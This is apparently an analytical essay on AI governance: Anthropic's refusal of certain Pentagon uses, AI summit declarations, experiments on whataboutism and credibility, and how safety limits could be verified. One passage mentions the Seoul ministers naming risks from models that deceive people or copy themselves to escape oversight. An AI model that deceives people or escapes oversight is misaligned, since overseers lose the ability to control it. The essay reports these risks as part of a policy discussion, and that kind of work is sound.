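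People who saw AI as beneficial were much more likely to support its military use, and this was the strongest predictor Jungherr and colleagues measured. People who favoured the use of force abroad were also more supportive. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mainly reduced support for fully autonomous killing and had little effect on views of the other uses. The researchers were surprised that people who thought AI was risky were more likely to support military AI, perhaps because they thought their country would need it against other countries that had it.

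Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public is "conditionally permissive". A government would probably face little resistance to using AI for intelligence or planning, or even for choosing targets if a person makes the final decision. The survey therefore gives some support to one of Anthropic's exclusions, but none of its six scenarios covered the other, which concerns surveillance of a country's own citizens.

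### Whether the framing bound anyone

Anthropic gave up something valuable. It lost its classified military work, and it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. Lin's injunction prevented much of the expected damage, and the government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation kept rising. A reputation for principle may also have won it some customers and staff. But Amodei could not have counted on a favourable ruling when he refused.

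It is harder to show that values framing caused the refusal. The framing alone cannot explain it, because OpenAI also promises democratic AI and still signed. One possible reason is that Amodei had named the uses he opposed, while OpenAI's promise was general enough to fit almost any contract with an elected government.

The timing is also ambiguous. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always excluded the two uses, so his January essay did not create the limits. But the essay appeared during the negotiations, and he repeated its argument to *The New York Times* in February. After that, accepting the Pentagon's clause would have meant publicly abandoning a position he had just defended. This resembles rhetorical entrapment, although nobody had to shame him and there is no direct evidence that fear of looking hypocritical affected his decision. In court, the company said that dropping the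 limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

Democratic values framing did not constrain the government. Trump and Hegseth had no record of promising restraint in the name of democracy that critics could cite against them, and Hegseth had a democratic argument of his own. The First Amendment restrained them only from punishing Anthropic for its views. The Pentagon can still use other companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's refusal mainly forced it to spend several months changing suppliers.

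One company's refusal would restrict a government more if its competitors also refused, and the dispute may have made them less likely to do so. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Lin's ruling gives such companies some protection for what they say. But unless the full D.C. Circuit overturns the September decision, a company that insists on its own limits still risks exclusion from all military work, including work under its customers' contracts.

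## What inconsistency does to international AI safety commitments

Governments that make an AI safety agreement have to trust one another about work they cannot easily see, such as how a laboratory tests a model before using it. The United States and its allies have asked other countries for that trust while arming autocracies, selling them surveillance AI and, in some cases, using facial recognition on their own streets. If other governments trust them less on safety as a result, that is a hypocrisy cost. It should worry even people who care little about democracy, because a failure to control advanced AI could harm every country.

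### What governments have signed

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, promised to cooperate on research and policy but accepted no specific limit.

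At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate "to protect and promote democratic values", according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and the EU signed a statement without that phrase. It was more specific about danger, naming models that help make chemical or biological weapons and models that deceive people or copy themselves to escape oversight. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK government announced that sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, had promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable.

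The ministers hoped to have proposals on such thresholds ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. The Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), contains none. It commends the earlier summits and deals mostly with access, jobs and energy. China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris of "excessive regulation". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes a British spokesperson's complaint that there was too little "practical clarity on global governance".

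The declaration from the February 2026 New Delhi summit has the most signatories but discusses danger the least. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the declaration was released, and the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Myanmar. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "human rights", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. It uses "democratic" once, in the name of a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, where the word means wide access.

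The one binding treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The first signatories, in September 2024, included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, according to Irish Tech News. The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe says the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by its members. At the end of June, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed no date of entry into force for the EU.

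Governments have dealt with military AI in separate, non-binding texts. In February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" in The Hague on responsible military use. The United States launched its own declaration the same month, and more than 50 countries have joined it, but China has not. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, again without China. At a third summit on military AI, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not.

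American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance.

| Text | United States | China | What it leaves out |
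|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Military uses |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Military uses; the duty to manage risk covers only models available commercially or publicly |
| Paris, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Military uses |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Any obligation; every initiative is voluntary |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | National defence; governments need not apply it to national security |
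| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led it | Did not join | Any way of checking |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | All other military uses; any way of checking |

A note to the Paris statement exempts military uses and describes this as the approach of the previous summits too. Almost everything the Pentagon wanted to do with Claude therefore falls outside the summit texts. A model that a laboratory uses only internally also falls outside them, at least under the Seoul ministers' wording on managing risk. Critics can call a government's conduct in these areas inconsistent, but they can rarely show that the government broke an AI safety agreement.

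The stated reasons for refusing to sign also had little to do with hypocrisy. Vance objected to regulation, and Britain to vagueness. If Western inconsistency has kept any country from signing, these texts show no obvious sign of it, perhaps because they require so little that a government can sign without trusting the other signatories.

### Accusing the critic

Whataboutism means answering an accusation by accusing the critic of something similar. In a 2024 article, the political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested how it affects Americans. In August and September 2021, they asked 2,452 adults to read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a country abused refugees in detention centres. In the other, it secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. The country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random, and in both stories the American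 government condemned it and threatened punishment.

The accused country then made no comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of double standards. Some participants read about similar American conduct that was recent, others about similar conduct from decades earlier, and others about the unrelated torture of terrorism suspects. They also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation. The table shows the change in support, in percentage points, compared with stories in which the country made no comment.

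| Accusation against the United States | Approval of American conduct | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | -18 | -10 |
| Similar but old | -13 | -9 |
| Unrelated | -7 | No significant change |

Approval fell by 21 points when the accuser was Russia and by 22 when it was Germany, although Chow and Levin had expected a friendly country's accusation to do more damage than a hostile one's. Participants who had read the recent accusation were also less likely to think that American criticism reflected a real commitment to democracy or human rights. Chow and Levin estimate that this loss of credibility accounts for nearly a third of the fall in approval.

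In January 2022 they repeated the experiment with 3,200 people and added replies from the American government. In the refugee story, admitting the problem and describing reforms reduced the damage to approval by 11 points, and citing America's wider record of helping refugees reduced it by 8. Dismissing the accusation as a distraction did not help. In the election story, none of the replies restored any approval.

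An obvious AI equivalent would be an American complaint about face scanning in China, which Beijing could answer by pointing to US immigration officers' use of Mobile Fortify to scan faces. Beijing's accusation would concern recent and similar conduct, the kind that did the most damage in the experiment. But the participants were Americans deciding whether their own government should criticise and punish another country, so the results do not show that a foreign government would doubt an American promise to test dangerous models.

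### Who makes the accusation

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, come closer to that question by surveying people abroad. In October 2024 they questioned 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, four countries that had not joined the sanctions on Russia. All respondents read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others that the International Criminal Court (ICC) had done so.

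The American accusation made people slightly less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support sanctions. The ICC's accusation had almost no effect on average, because people reacted in opposite ways. It raised belief in Russia's guilt by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale among people who doubted that Russia was guilty and trusted the court, although that estimate is not quite statistically significant. The American accusation lowered that belief by 4.4 points among people who already thought Russia was probably guilty but distrusted the United States.

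Chaudoin and Lim explain this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Russia is guilty and expects the accuser to be right only four times in ten. After the accusation, they should put the chance of guilt at 40 per cent. If they expected the accuser to be right seven times in ten, they should put it at 70 per cent (own calculation).

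Trust in the United States also fell by about 1.5 points when it made the accusation, while trust in the ICC rose by about 1.8 when the court made it. This surprised Chaudoin and Lim, because sources that say the same thing should usually gain or lose trust together. They suggest that people may expect a court, but not a foreign ministry, to investigate and weigh evidence.

The experiment varied who made the accusation but did not mention anything the accuser had done. People may distrust the United States because of its inconsistency, its wars or its power, and the survey cannot separate these reasons. Whatever the reason, the result is useful for AI safety. An American warning about a dangerous Chinese model might make some people in India or Turkey less worried about it, while the same warning from an international body could be more effective. The Seoul ministers welcomed an independent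 international scientific report on AI safety, which could provide such warnings.

### How developing countries see the language

In a passage quoted by SIPRI, Matias Spektor, a Brazilian professor of international relations, wrote that the developing world "sees hypocrisy" when Washington describes its rivalry with Beijing and Moscow as democracy against autocracy. He added that many people there think Western talk of democracy serves Western interests. In Carnegie Council's *Amoral American Power, with Professor Matias Spektor* (2026), he gave the example of President Biden hosting the Summit for Democracy and also travelling to Riyadh to meet Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. He also said that the West criticized countries that would not condemn Russia for killing civilians in Ukraine but was silent about civilians in Gaza.

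Spektor says many people outside the United States found President Trump refreshing because he makes no claim to moral superiority. Spektor does not share their relief, because a government that claims to act on principle gives weaker countries a standard to hold it to, even if it often fails them. Without that claim, he thinks, those countries face "coercive diplomacy alone".

Some governments cite double standards in this way. The Munich Security Conference quotes Maneesh Gobin, then foreign minister of Mauritius, who said his country had voted to condemn Russia's invasion because it respects territorial integrity. He added that nobody applied the same standard to Mauritius's claim to the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain then controlled. Gobin wanted the West to apply the norm to Mauritius as well. A country that takes this view of AI would probably sign a safety agreement and then demand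 that the countries that wrote it follow it.

The Munich Security Conference interprets complaints about Western double standards as pressure on the West to become more consistent. In *Never mind hypocrisy, the West faces another challenge*, Drezner (2024) argues that Western governments would win more friends by returning to open trade than by admitting double standards. The New Delhi summit offers some support for his view, since much of its declaration concerns access to AI, and 90 countries signed it alongside governments whose rights records they may well distrust. Only an agreement that required real sacrifices from its signatories would test whether access still mattered more than consistency.

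### How China uses the gap

Chinese diplomats make good use of Western inconsistency. China's State Council Information Office regularly publishes a report on human rights violations in the United States, in response to the State Department's reports on other countries. In 2020, after Washington began urging allies to remove Chinese companies from their networks, China proposed a data security initiative that opposed mass surveillance of other states. The initiative did not name the United States, but the target was clear because Edward Snowden had exposed American surveillance of foreign phone and internet traffic in 2013.

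Xi Jinping applied the same approach to AI in October 2023, when he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its social system, and objects to exclusive groups and ideological divisions that hold others back. That objection is clearly aimed at American chip controls and "democratic AI". In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 sponsors. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai.

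China avoids some hypocrisy by promising less. It says that each state may choose its own system, so selling cameras to a dictator does not contradict its foreign policy the way it would contradict a pledge to defend democracy. Diplomats from non-aligned countries may find this position easier to accept than lectures from a partner.

But China has also made promises it does not keep. The 2023 initiative calls for protecting privacy and personal data, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Yet the Chinese government runs a large censorship system, requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and has used a data platform in Xinjiang to select people for detention. Beraja and colleagues found that less democratic countries bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. China's support for AI safety has also been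 inconsistent, since it signed at the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits but not at Seoul.

Western governments could point all this out, and Chow and Levin's results suggest that the accusation would be about as effective from them as from anyone else. But it would probably lower trust in China without raising trust in the West, and agreements between the two require some trust in both.

### When distrust on rights becomes distrust on safety

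A promise not to spy on dissidents is different from a promise to test a model for dangerous abilities. Rulers who repress their critics have a selfish reason to prevent an AI system from escaping control, because it would threaten them too. China's conduct in Xinjiang is therefore weak evidence about whether it would honour an agreement to keep AI under human control. For the same reason, someone might doubt an American promise about facial recognition and still believe one about biological weapons.

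A government's conduct on rights is better evidence of whether it will keep a safety promise when the same weakness could undermine that promise. One such weakness is the way the government makes its promises. The Department of Homeland Security's limits on face recognition disappeared within weeks of a change of president, and so did the requirement in Biden's executive order that developers share safety test results with the government. A foreign negotiator could conclude from either case that a president's promise may not outlast the presidency. The negotiator would learn less from an American arms sale to Saudi Arabia, because Congress and several presidents have allowed such sales for decades and the United States never promised to end them.

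Secrecy can also weaken commitments on both democratic values and AI safety. If a government will not tell its own legislature how often it uses spyware, other governments will doubt that it would report an accident with a secret military model. The breach shows how the government behaves when nobody can see, and safety commitments depend on that behavior.

A rights breach is also stronger evidence of how a government will treat its safety commitments if the same people would make both decisions. A police force's misuse of cameras is weak evidence about the scientists in a national AI safety institute. Other governments can learn more when a defence ministry punishes a company for limiting the use of its model, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic, because one of Anthropic's limits came partly from doubts about the model's reliability.

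### How much trust a breach should cost

The effect of a breach depends on how much more likely it is to come from an untrustworthy government than from a trustworthy one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a government is a keeper, meaning one that generally honours its promises. The observer expects a visible breach from 20 per cent of keepers and 60 per cent of non-keepers in a given period. Once a breach occurs, Bayes' rule gives:

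P(keeper, given a breach) = (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 33%

So one breach nearly halves the observer's trust. If both kinds of government were equally likely to commit the breach, the observer would learn nothing from it. With a 60 per cent chance of a breach for both, trust would stay at 60 per cent, since 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose a breach of rights is only slightly more common among governments that would cheat on safety commitments (40 per cent) than among those that would not (30 per cent). A breach then lowers an observer's estimate of the chance that a government will keep its safety commitments from 60 to 53 per cent. By the same formula, an openly self-interested government has less to lose. If the observer had given it only a 10 per cent chance of keeping its commitments, the breach in the first example would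 lower that to about 4 per cent, a loss of 6 points instead of 27 (own calculations, with invented figures).

Values framing can therefore badly damage the credibility of a government that many people believe, but it does little harm to one that nobody believes. It also does little harm where breaches are routine. If other governments assume that every large exporter sells weapons to autocrats, another sale will not change their estimate much. Real observers are less consistent than this, and may treat one memorable case as proof of a general pattern. They may also trust a government more when it acts in line with its promises. In the first example, a period with no visible breach would raise trust from 60 to 75 per cent.

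### Commitments that need less trust

A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it, because they can check it or because breaking it would harm whoever made it. Checkable commitments can work even between governments that think badly of each other.

Suppose a country gains 10 from a safety agreement if the other side complies and loses 10 if the other side cheats. Without inspections, the country should join only if it thinks the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to comply, so it should refuse at 33 per cent, the figure after the breach above. Now suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of cheating early enough to limit the loss to 1. The average loss from cheating falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and the country should join if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 1.9 ÷ 11.9, or about 16 per cent (own calculation, with invented figures). It should therefore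 join even if its estimate is still 33 per cent. Inspections should also make cheating rarer, because a government that expects to be caught gains less from trying.

In a 1987 nuclear arms control treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, although neither trusted the other's system of government. AI is harder to inspect than a missile, and the main difficulty is deciding what to measure.

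The leading AI companies began arguing about this publicly in late 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower figures meaning better prediction.

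Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

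OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce competitors, and OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic. Yet they could discuss a number without settling which of them had the better principles. A Chinese laboratory could also accept a measured limit without agreeing that democracies deserve to lead, but it could not accept a limit presented as part of a democratic coalition's victory.

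Kaplan's figures also show the trouble with measuring computing power, which is the easiest part of AI development to check because inspectors can count chips and see how much electricity a data centre uses. Biden's 2023 order told companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. A limit on computing power would be hard to cheat, but it would catch fewer of the dangerous models each year as developers learn to do more with the same chips. Perplexity is closer to what the limit is meant to control, but a laboratory can manipulate it.

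Checks also need an inspector the other side believes. Chaudoin and Lim's results suggest that an international body would persuade more people in India or Turkey than American officials would, even if both reported the same thing. That body would need access to military projects and to models that laboratories use only internally. Governments have mostly kept both out of the agreements they have signed.
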